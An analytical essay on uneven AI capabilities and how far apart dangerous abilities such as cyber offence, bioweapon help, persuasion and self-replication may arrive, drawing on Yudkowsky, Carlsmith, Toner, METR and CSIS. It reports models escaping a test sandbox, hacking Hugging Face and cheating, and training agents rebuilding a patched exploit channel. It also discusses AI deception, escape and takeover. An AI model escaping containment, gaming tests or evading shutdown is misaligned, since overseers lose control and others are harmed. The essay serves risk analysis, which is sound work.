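# Uneven AI capabilities and the staggered arrival of dangerous abilities

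## Why the order of arrival matters

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems have uneven abilities. A model that writes good software may fail at a puzzle that a child solves at a glance, and users often cannot predict which tasks it will get wrong. Researchers say such a system has a jagged capability profile, meaning that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs markedly from that of humans. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so people assume that someone who can follow a graduate physics course can also count the loops in a tangle of string.

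An AI model that is strong in one area can be weak in another, so it is worth testing each ability separately. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a test of six leading models on 85 small visual puzzles, including some with tangled loops. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model with strong results in reasoning and coding, solved 3.5% of the puzzles. The best of the six, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. Three human participants averaged 96.1% and made no mistakes on the tangled loops, where every model scored zero. Three people are a small sample, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters.

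A particular weakness may not last. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) covers newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and finds that they count objects well and are close to or better than people at identifying what a picture contains, but that their visual and spatial reasoning remains less consistent. Those tests differ from the loop puzzles, so they do not show whether the newer models can solve them. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner describes similar unevenness in older models, which answered about half of a set of PhD-level questions but struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice.

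Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, thinks people focus too much on where AI will end up and too little on the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them. Part of her reason is that the order affects who gets hurt, who gains power and who can respond, all of which affects what developers build next. For abilities that could kill a great many people, the order may determine whether society sees a small disaster before it faces a large one.

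### Five dangerous abilities

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute substantially to large-scale harm, whether a person misuses it or the system acts on its own. Being impressive is not enough. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts a skill as dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. Much of the worry about catastrophe concerns five abilities:

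- Cyber offence is the ability to find flaws in software and break in through them. Hospitals, banks and power grids all run on software, so a small group with this ability could disable a good deal of ordinary life.
- Biological weapons assistance means guiding someone through making or releasing a pathogen. A contagious pathogen keeps spreading after its release, and one success could kill far more people than the attackers could ever reach themselves.
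- Persuasion could sway voters or officials at scale. It could also get people to do physical work for a system that has no hands.
- Self-replication and autonomy cover a system's ability to copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control and to carry on there without supervision, at which point switching off the original no longer stops it.
- Research automation is the ability to do the work of AI researchers, which could bring forward every other ability on this list.

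A developer or a government can set a capability threshold for each dangerous ability, which is a level defined in advance at which stronger safeguards are due. The arrival gap is the time between two abilities reaching their thresholds. Whether these gaps last weeks or years matters because an older argument treats danger from AI as a single moment.

### The first critical try

Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. When a bridge falls, they work out why and build the next one better. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that this method stops working once an AI system is capable enough to kill everyone, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. He calls the first operation of such a system the "first critical try". It begins a critical period, during which a serious failure could be impossible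 to correct. In his view, people can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems beforehand, but what they learn must be enough to get the first critical try right.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the idea more precisely in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He places the try at the point where AI first has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning roughly that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Until then, people are safe at least partly because the system cannot do this, but afterwards they are safe only if it does not try. Carlsmith adds that nobody may notice when that point arrives, and that getting through it once is not enough, because the next, stronger system poses the same problem again. He also notes that people sometimes get hard things right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers had practised in conditions that were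 less dangerous but similar enough. His main worry about AI is that such practice may not be available.

Carlsmith thinks the moment when a single system gets the advantage may never come, because the rest of the world, with its defences and its own AI, could stay strong enough relative to any one system. He finds it harder to rule out that several systems together could get it, by coordinating or by grabbing power at around the same time.

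Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims: that the first critical try has to succeed, and that earlier experiments and failures teach nothing. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's later essay *Irretrievability or Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), his defenders reply that early failures obviously teach something and that the question was always whether they teach enough. That seems the right question, and the answer depends on how many failures come before the critical try, how closely they resemble it, and how long people have to act on them. All three depend on the order in which dangerous abilities arrive and the time between them.

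### Partial thresholds

Yudkowsky himself describes several routes to the critical try. *AGI Ruin* lists a system that can design molecule-sized machinery and has permission to build it. A second system can design the machinery, get onto the internet without permission and pay a human to put the ingredients together. A third can hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself, a fourth can treat people as "manipulable machinery", and a fifth can improve itself until it can do some of these things. The second route requires scientific skill, hacking and a way to get a human to cooperate, while the fourth requires only manipulation and a way to communicate with people.

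If one very capable mind acquires all these abilities at about the same time, the differences between the routes matter little, and a single critical try describes the situation well. If the abilities arrive at different times, there are several partial thresholds instead of one critical point, and each makes some harms possible while others remain out of reach. The full catastrophic combination, a set of abilities that together suffice for an irrecoverable catastrophe, is complete only at the last threshold. People disagree about which abilities belong to that set.

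CSIS describes each kind of harm as having a gate, the point where that harm becomes feasible for a given actor. The actor climbs towards the gate on a ladder whose rungs include expertise, money, materials and access, and AI can supply missing rungs. The height of a gate measures how difficult the harm is to bring about, not how bad it would be, so a terrible outcome can have a low gate.

According to CSIS, AI has brought actors closer to dangerous capabilities in cyberspace than in other areas. Hacking happens entirely on computers, and AI training favours skills, like coding, whose results are easy to check. A model can write propaganda in bulk, but political influence also requires an audience. It can give sophisticated laboratory guidance, but the recipient still needs to obtain biological materials and do the experiments. Nuclear weapons are even further out of reach because they require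 enriched uranium, which no model can supply.

An incident from July 2026 shows what failure at a partial threshold can look like. OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The attack was serious and no person had ordered it, but it was recoverable. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events within hours, outside analysts reviewed the evidence, and CSIS could write up lessons for policymakers. It is much harder to infer how the same models would have fared with a more destructive aim, because in this case they were only after test answers.

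### Misuse and autonomous action

The Hugging Face attack also raises the question of whether harm comes from misuse or autonomous action. In misuse, a person wants to do harm and the model does what they ask. In autonomous action, the system takes harmful steps that its developers and users did not intend. CSIS distinguishes the two by remarking that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned (departing from what its makers and users intend), and vice versa.

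Human misuse requires different abilities from the model than a system acting on its own does, because people already have much of what they need. A terrorist group has hands, money, a motive and perhaps a laboratory, so it may lack only one ability. A system acting on its own has to obtain those things without being switched off.

A criminal who rents a model over the internet has no use for its ability to copy itself, but a system trying to escape its developer could hardly succeed without that ability. In biology, the person is better placed than the system. Good guidance might supply the last thing a trained team with a laboratory needs, while a system with the same knowledge still needs someone to do the lab work. In Yudkowsky's best-known scenario, the AI bribes or persuades a human who doesn't know what he is dealing with, so it needs money or persuasion as well as scientific knowledge.

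Many harms are therefore likely to become possible through misuse before they become possible through autonomous action. Cyber offence may be an exception, because it requires no physical action and CSIS judges that the models in the July incident completed many of the steps by themselves.

### Three patterns of arrival

Suppose first that all five abilities pass their thresholds within a few months of one another. The partial thresholds would still exist, but nobody would have much time to use them. A developer might see its first alarming cyber incident in spring and have a system with the full combination by autumn, before anyone had finished investigating the incident or changed how the company trains its models. People would enter the critical period understanding little more than they did before the first warning.

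According to one timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI had a warning weeks before the July incident and did not prevent it, which gives some idea of how fast organisations learn. Models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI discovered this after it caused an outage, patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. Within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel, and they later used it in the attack. This is one reconstruction of events at one company, and a bigger scare might have produced a slower and more thorough response.

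The abilities could also arrive years apart, in which case the catastrophe cannot happen until the last necessary one, called the gating capability, arrives. For instance, systems might hack very well for years but still be unable to keep themselves running outside their developer's computers. Of the three patterns, this one leaves the most room for trial and error. Dangerous systems would misbehave, people would catch and study them, and everyone would survive each failure, so people could learn from it. Time between failures also helps people recover. Carlsmith imagines one AI agent escaping and copying itself in one country, and a second doing the same in another. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have regained full control before the second begins, whereas they would have to deal with both at once if the gap were only a few days.

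Even so, all that practice would take place without the missing ability, and some problems may not show up until it arrives. *AGI Ruin* gives the example of a system that deceives its developers by acting better behaved than it is. Lacking better information, Yudkowsky guesses that this problem falls in the middle of the order in which such problems appear, so about half would appear only after it. People dispute whether gradual progress rules out sudden danger at the end. Ten years without a catastrophe could also mislead, since it might mean that the safeguards work or only that the missing ability has not arrived.

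The abilities might instead arrive years apart, and each might do grave harm on its own. A few people could start a pandemic with a model's help, without self-replicating software or automated research. People would have plenty to learn from in such a world, but only after terrible harm, and the lessons might not carry over from one domain to the next. Learning to release security fixes faster teaches a software company little about stopping a virus from spreading among people. One commenter on *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes something close to this as a series of one-shot problems. In the commenter's example, surviving one lethal asteroid does little to prepare people for the next. Nuclear weapons can stop the first, which comes with ten years' notice, but the second comes with six months' notice, and the third is too big for all the nuclear weapons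 in the world.

Early harms could also make later ones more likely. Carlsmith observes that a war, a natural disaster or another breakdown of order might make grabbing power more attractive to many AI systems at once. A severe cyberattack or an engineered epidemic could presumably do the same, and would leave governments with less attention for whatever arrived next.

More than one pattern can hold at a time. If AI can help with biological weapons years before it can self-replicate, people can misuse that one ability to do grave harm while the system still lacks an ability it needs to take over by itself. The gaps between abilities may also change length. Toner reports a common view that once AI can automate AI research, it will use that research to get good at everything it is still bad at. She thinks jaggedness may well persist, but allows that this view could be right. If it is, abilities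 that had looked years apart could arrive within months of each other.

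## How unevenness is measured and what causes it

The term "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 field experiment in which researchers at Harvard, Wharton and elsewhere had management consultants work with AI. According to Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the AI made the consultants much better at some realistic tasks and worse at others that looked similar. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the study, explains in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that the researchers wanted a name for successes and failures that didn't follow human intuitions about difficulty. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later popularised a variant, "jagged intelligence".

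The original frontier separated work where AI helped a consultant from work where it did harm, but people now use the word for a model's whole pattern of abilities. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index applies it to models that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot reliably tell the time.

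### The jaggedness index

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, by Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), proposes a way to quantify how uneven a model's capabilities are. The first step is to choose a comparison group, either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. The model is compared with a group because individuals are uneven too. It counts as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the group's.

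The next step puts every task on the same scale by asking how far the model's score lies from the human average, measured in standard deviations (the usual statistical measure of how widely scores spread):

$$z_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's score on task $i$, $\mu_i$ is the human average, $\sigma_i$ is the human standard deviation, and $C$ is a limit, such as 3. Any result beyond the limit counts as $C$ or $-C$. Without this clipping, one vastly superhuman result would outweigh the rest, and a task that no human can do could produce an infinite score.

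The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of these clipped scores across all $N$ tasks, where $\bar{z}$ is their average:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})^2}$$

The index runs from 0 to $C$ and measures only spread, so a model scores 0 whether it is two standard deviations above people at everything or two below. Morris and colleagues track the trend by subtracting the previous generation's index from the new generation's, so a negative result means the models are getting less uneven.

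They work through two generations of Google's Gemini, using a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, raw score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Visual reasoning, raw score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| Mathematics, $z$ | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual reasoning, $z$ | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
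| Average $z$ | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro got 6.96 more mathematics questions right than the average contestant, which is 1.99 standard deviations. With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two scores, so 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on the puzzles give 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved at both tasks but much more at the puzzles, so the distance shrank and the index fell by about 0.6.

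Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method, and the fall is weak evidence that models' abilities are becoming more even. Part of the fall comes from the limits of the tests. The mathematics test has 15 questions, so even a perfect score is only 2.50 standard deviations above the average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had little room to score higher. A model with full marks on both tests would get an index of about 0.47, however much its underlying abilities differed.

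The mathematics contestants are experts, whereas the people who did the puzzles are not. If the models were compared with ordinary adults in mathematics too, both would presumably reach the limit of 3 there, and their indices would be about 2.01 and 1.26. The index would still fall, but both models would look far more jagged.

The limit is somewhat arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges, and it hides the results that matter most for safety. A model four standard deviations better than human experts at finding software flaws would get the same score of 3 as one ten standard deviations better. The choice of tasks matters even more. Five mathematics tests would make almost any model's abilities look smooth, and adding one awkward visual test could make them look jagged.

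The paper's sample profile covers five tasks, none of which is a dangerous ability, and three of its bars are invented for illustration. For cybersecurity, Morris and colleagues suggest comparing AI with expert programmers, which seems workable. It is hard to think of an equivalent for self-replication, since people do not copy themselves between computers and there is no human average to subtract.

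### Measurements with more tasks

A broader test shows the opposite trend. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides intelligence into ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human cognition and awards up to ten points for each, with full marks for matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 (2023) scores 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but like GPT-4 it gets zero for storing new long-term memories. The standard deviation of the ten scores, calculated from the paper's table, rises from 2.7 points to 3.1.

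Four of GPT-4's scores were zero, and a scale that stops at zero narrows the spread of a weak model's scores. Relative to the average score, the spread nearly halved from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Whether GPT-5 is more jagged than GPT-4 therefore depends on whether the spread is measured in absolute terms or relative to the average score.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) scores the same ten abilities in a way that penalises unevenness, because a person with one extreme deficiency usually functions badly overall. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, for example, would give both models an overall score of zero because they score zero on memory.

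*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) drew on 19,535 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. Two language models rated how heavily each question draws on abilities such as memory, planning and social understanding. A statistical model then estimated how demanding a question could be before each of six AI systems began to fail, much like finding the height a high jumper can clear instead of counting successful jumps. Results varied more across abilities than across model families. Competing developers' models seem to share many strengths and weaknesses, which suggests causes in how the whole industry builds them.

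The profiles still cannot provide a proper jaggedness index, because a high level in one ability isn't equivalent to the same level in another and the scale has not yet been validated against human performance. Very few of the questions reach the second-highest level of difficulty and none reaches the highest, so the test also provides little information about the extreme strengths that would worry a safety researcher.

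*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make the missing comparison between models and people. Adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks as the models under the same conditions, and each model would receive a percentile in each of ten mental faculties. The paper's published profiles describe hypothetical systems, partly because there are few good tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking).

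Adding more tasks does not help if the questions are bad. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used benchmarks, from 2% of one mathematics test to 42% of another. Chance also affects the results. *GENSTRAT* (2026) measured unevenness across many strategy games, then ranked nine models twice using random halves of the same data. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.57, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

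Models' performance also varies within a single task, which an average score doesn't show. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In a problem about Oliver picking kiwis, the added detail was that five of them were smaller than average. Every model did substantially worse on the altered problems. An attacker who can keep rephrasing a request until something works can still use a dangerous ability that is unreliable. Unreliability is a bigger obstacle for a system acting unsupervised, because it has to recover from its own mistakes.

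### Why some abilities come first

Toner offers four general causes of unevenness. She does not use them to rank the dangerous abilities, but together they roughly predict which should lead and which should lag.

Toner's first cause, which CSIS also mentions, is whether a computer can check the answer. If it can, developers can let a model attempt a problem many times and reward the successful attempts, and models have improved quickly at mathematics and programming as a result. Toner contrasts these subjects with business strategy, where results may take years, and with arranging a child's summer camps, which is not intellectually hard but gives no clear signal of success.

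Success is easiest to check in cyber offence, because a program can detect within seconds whether a break-in worked. In research automation, it is easy to check that code runs faster, but finding out whether a line of research was worth pursuing can take months. For self-replication, it is easy to verify that a copy runs, but harder to verify that it can keep running undetected for a year. Testing persuasion requires responses from real people. In biology, a computer can mark exam answers, but only laboratory work can show whether a set of instructions produces a working pathogen.

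The second cause is whether someone can supply a task's context as text. A codebase is already text. Toner's opposite example is a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown and has to use several awkward web portals, work out which guidance is out of date and know whom to call for an exception. This difference again favours cyber offence and research automation, although research teams also rely on a lot that nobody writes down. In persuasion, a chat with a stranger contains much of its own context, but winning over a minister may depend on years of alliances and grudges. Self-replication looks somewhat like the grant manager's job, since the system would need accounts, payments and computers that it had never used before. Published laboratory methods often leave out the practical skill needed to make them work.

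Toner's third cause is whether anyone is trying to make the AI fail. Research automation is the easiest of the five in this respect, because a scientist and her students all want their AI to succeed. In the other four, the AI faces opponents. Targets of persuasion may be suspicious, and suppliers of biological materials may check who is ordering them. Hackers face defenders but can usually try again elsewhere. Self-replication is the hardest, because the developer and the owners of the computers would all want to shut the system down, and it would have to evade them every day.

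The consequences of mistakes make that difference larger. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* is a debate between Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan about how quickly AI can spread into messy real-world work. Narayanan argues that AI research tools became useful before shopping agents because a flawed report does less harm than a wrong purchase. By the same reasoning, a failed phishing email does an attacker almost no harm, while a single mistake could expose an escaped AI system.

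The last cause is whether the task is physical. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds parts in a machine shop, finds that they don't quite fit and rebuilds them. She doubts that a system without decades of such tinkering could advise him well over a video call, though she acknowledges that robots already run some materials experiments. The need for physical work limits AI most in biology, somewhat in persuasion, where meeting in person builds trust, and very little in the other abilities.

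Together, these causes suggest that cyber offence will arrive first and research automation soon after, with programming ahead of research judgement. Persuasion should come next, and systems should be able to persuade people in one-to-one conversation well before they can exert political influence. Self-replication follows, because its individual steps are easier than lasting survival. Biology comes last if the system has to do everything itself.

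This order depends on how much weight each cause gets, and Toner doesn't weight them. Someone who thought opposition mattered more than physical work could put self-replication last. Biological assistance comes earlier in the order for misuse, where people do the laboratory work. Some abilities also become dangerous at a lower level of skill than others. AI could be worse at biological assistance than at hacking and still reach the dangerous level in biology first, if modest help is enough to make a novice dangerous.

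Other explanations place the cause inside the model. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) presumes that the unevenness comes from missing abilities, including metacognition. People can notice and correct their own mistakes, so they can recover from a string of errors even when a machine is better at each step. If a lack of metacognition is part of the cause, it should hinder self-replication and long research projects more than a quick break-in.

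An experiment on a toy problem provides some evidence that unevenness begins during training. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) trained a network on a prediction task that required it to work out certain sums along the way. The network developed only a patchy ability to do these sums, which partly explained its uneven performance on the prediction task.

### Whether the unevenness will last

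Many people expect AI's weak spots to disappear. Toner's favourite example is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. The chart's single vertical axis cannot show a system that is strong at some tasks and weak at others. Toner finds the same assumption in talk of "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that could take over any computer-based job without the employer having to change anything.

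There are better reasons to expect AI capabilities to become more even than extrapolating a trend. Developers work hardest on whatever is holding their systems back, and Mollick points out that mathematics improved rapidly once it became an obvious barrier. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to endure, but concede that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked, much as automated research might remove weaknesses. Mollick also discusses a different argument from the writer Tomas Pueyo, who says that human ability is roughly fixed while AI improves quickly, so AI will eventually surpass every person even at the things it is relatively bad at.

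Mollick is not convinced, because some weaknesses may be much harder to fix than others. Current models do not permanently learn from new tasks, and he thinks this could keep them from doing many human jobs even as they become superhuman elsewhere. The zeros for memory that Hendrycks and colleagues report fit this limitation. Mitchell attributes the inconsistency to language models learning by predicting text instead of actively exploring the world. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who has said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and considers the problem fundamental. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) cites research in which larger models did worse on certain benchmarks and extra reasoning steps reduced accuracy.

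The causes Toner identifies give her another reason to expect unevenness to continue. Several have more to do with the world than with the model, so even a more capable model would have to deal with unwritten rules, hostile users and equipment that must be operated by hand. She accepts that AI may surpass people at most or all things in the long run, so her disagreement with Pueyo is smaller than it looks. AI's abilities could all exceed the human level and still be uneven.

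For catastrophic risk, the time between the arrivals of dangerous abilities matters more than how uneven AI capabilities are. Suppose persuasion trails hacking by an amount that takes two years to make up at the current pace. If progress doubles in speed, the gap shrinks to one year, even though capabilities are as uneven as before. Dangerous abilities can therefore arrive close together even if capabilities remain uneven.

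Evidence about how well skills learned from games, code and simulations carry over to messier tasks could change minds on both sides. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, asks how well they carry over to tasks such as making money, surviving outside a developer's control and avoiding being shut down. Narayanan thinks AI will have to learn much of this slowly, by working inside real organisations, but he agrees that strong transfer from this easier training would count against his view. Cotra points out that a proper test requires knowing what the model was trained on, which outsiders do not know.

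## Why related abilities can still arrive at different times

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, as we would expect if skills carry over well from one kind of task to another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how more than a dozen benchmarks (standard tests) rank the same models. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Even so, two dangerous abilities can improve together for years and cross their thresholds years apart.

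### The general factor

Researchers often study this pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of test scores that captures the most variation between models. If this one average captures most of that variation, the models differ mainly along a single dimension. That dimension is called a general factor, a term borrowed from research on human intelligence.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied the method to 77 models and eight benchmarks. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the top three for about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second gave more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming. The components also let Ruan and colleagues predict how well GPT-4 would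 do at multi-step agent tasks from the results of weaker models.

Two later analyses of newer models give similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) finds 79% among 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. The same model can appear more than once, at different effort settings. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share at about half. Epoch's collection includes tests of video understanding and computer use, and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores. Either might explain the lower figure.

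In human intelligence tests, the first factor's share is typically 40–60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). By this measure, abilities are more strongly correlated in models than in people, which is surprising because models fail at some puzzles that children can solve. Part of the explanation is that a model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 at almost everything, so any sample that spans several years will show strong correlations. When Zhu removed the part of every score that a model's release date could predict, the first factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample was too small to rule out a true fall of zero, or one twice as large.

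The general factor may also be getting weaker. On four benchmarks, Krakauer finds that it explains 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The later group has only four models, so this is weak evidence.

Epoch also found a smaller second dimension, of borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on it are good at agent tasks and bad at vision and mathematics. The dimension is called "Claudiness" because the top five models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds much the same pattern in later models, although the mathematics gap may be narrowing.

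Epoch offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and need separate work, but developers improve them together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

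In the deep world, making a model better at programming also makes it better at dangerous tasks such as hacking and guiding people through virology. In the contingent world, each ability improves only as fast as somebody works on it, and few customers want software that can copy itself.

Benchmark data cannot settle whether dangerous abilities will arrive together or at different times, partly because so few benchmarks measure those abilities. To build the separate cyber score in *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks because its general collection contained almost no cyber benchmarks. The general factor mostly summarizes performance on exam questions, mathematics and code. Persuasion and self-replication may follow it closely, but these analyses do not test that.

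### Time horizons in different domains

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures task difficulty across subjects on one scale: the time a skilled person needs to do the task. A model's time horizon is the task length, on this scale, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean two hours of independent work, since a model often finishes such a task much faster than a person would.

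METR's best-known figures come from software tasks, so its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the same idea to nine existing benchmarks. For each, METR estimated how long the tasks take people and found the horizon that best fitted the models' published scores.

Horizons for software, science questions and mathematics contests ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks may be part of the reason. On one of the two computer-use tests, they were involved in more than 75% of the failures that its creators examined. Self-driving was improving much more slowly. Tesla's system took about 20 months to double its horizon, compared with about three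 months for models on a mathematics contest.

METR calls each of these results noisy. Many benchmarks had no human timings, and some published only an overall score, so METR had to assume how quickly performance falls as tasks get longer. Even so, a 40-fold difference is too large for rough timings to explain. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

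Newer work also measures offensive cyber, one of the dangerous abilities. Peters (2025) estimated in June 2025 that the best models had a horizon of six minutes on offensive cyber tasks, doubling roughly every five months. METR's figure for software was around 100 minutes at about that time. A 2026 Lyptus Research study, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, estimated a cyber horizon of about three hours for newer models and a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Going from six minutes to three hours at that rate would take 28 months, but the models were less than a year apart, so most of the difference probably comes from the studies' methods. Comparing horizon lengths between one team's cyber tasks and another's software tasks therefore requires a lot of caution.

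Growth rates look more consistent. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Its February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months, and two new models have since beaten both trends. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. Similar rates make sense because hacking is largely a software skill. Progress is slower when models must answer without writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) finds doubling times of 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject, though it describes the differences between subjects as noisy.

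According to *BixBench3* (2026), one software benchmark has projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, while most existing biology benchmarks consist of short questions or isolated analyses. Without a good equivalent in biology, it is hard to say how far AI's abilities there trail its abilities in software, or whether they trail at all.

A model can also be much better at some parts of a dangerous ability, such as research automation, than at others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new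 AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

### Calculating the arrival gap

Someone training for a marathon gets fitter for every distance at once, but can run five kilometres long before forty-two. Dangerous abilities could behave the same way. Statisticians describe test scores with a latent factor model, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out for language models. A simplified version writes ability $i$ at time $t$ as

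$$a_i(t) = \lambda_i\, g(t) + s_i$$

Here $g(t)$ is general ability, which rises over time. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly ability $i$ depends on it, and $s_i$ is a part specific to that ability, such as the effect of extra training data. Each danger also has its own bar, $b_i$, the level at which the ability becomes dangerous. Ability $i$ reaches its bar when general ability reaches

$$G_i = \frac{b_i - s_i}{\lambda_i}$$

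If general ability rises at a steady rate $r$, the time between the first danger and the second is

$$t_2 - t_1 = \frac{G_2 - G_1}{r}$$

The arrival gap is the distance between the bars, measured in general ability, divided by the rate of progress. As long as the specific parts stay fixed, the two abilities are perfectly correlated but still arrive at different times unless $G_1$ and $G_2$ are equal. Correlation does not measure this gap because it does not depend on score levels. For example, scores that rise from 5% to 15% on one test can correlate perfectly with scores that rise from 60% to 90% on another.

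Time horizons turn this into months. Suppose that both dangers depend on the same horizon, that it doubles every $T$ months, and that the dangers require tasks of length $H_1$ and $H_2$. Then

$$t_2 - t_1 = T \log_2\!\left(\frac{H_2}{H_1}\right)$$

For example, one danger might require a model that can complete 10-hour tasks and another a model that can complete 80-hour tasks. The second task length is eight times the first, or three doublings. METR (2026) puts the doubling time over 2019–2025 at seven months, which gives a gap of 21 months. A doubling time of four months, close to AISI's figure for software, gives a gap of 12 months. Before correcting an error that affected its measurements, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, which gives a gap of about nine months.

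| Second danger's tasks are longer by | Doublings | Gap at 7 months per doubling | Gap at 4 months | Gap at 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 7 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 8 times | 3 | 21 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 64 times | 6 | 42 months | 24 months | 18 months |

METR's comparison of domains provides a rough check of the formula. Its computer-use horizons were about 50 times shorter than its software horizons, a gap of 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the formula gives a lag of 23 months, which agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind.

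Two dangers that need exactly the same skill can still arrive at different times if one requires more reliability. A criminal may be content with a model that succeeds half the time, while an escaped system needs a success rate nearer 99%. Where METR had only an overall score, it assumed that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. On that assumption, a model that completes a task half the time needs about 2.3 more doublings of its horizon to succeed 80% of the time, and about 7.7 to succeed 99% of the time. At four months per doubling, that is about nine months for 80% and two and a half years for 99%. The 99% figure is a long extrapolation, and METR says that it would need many more tasks to measure that level of reliability accurately.

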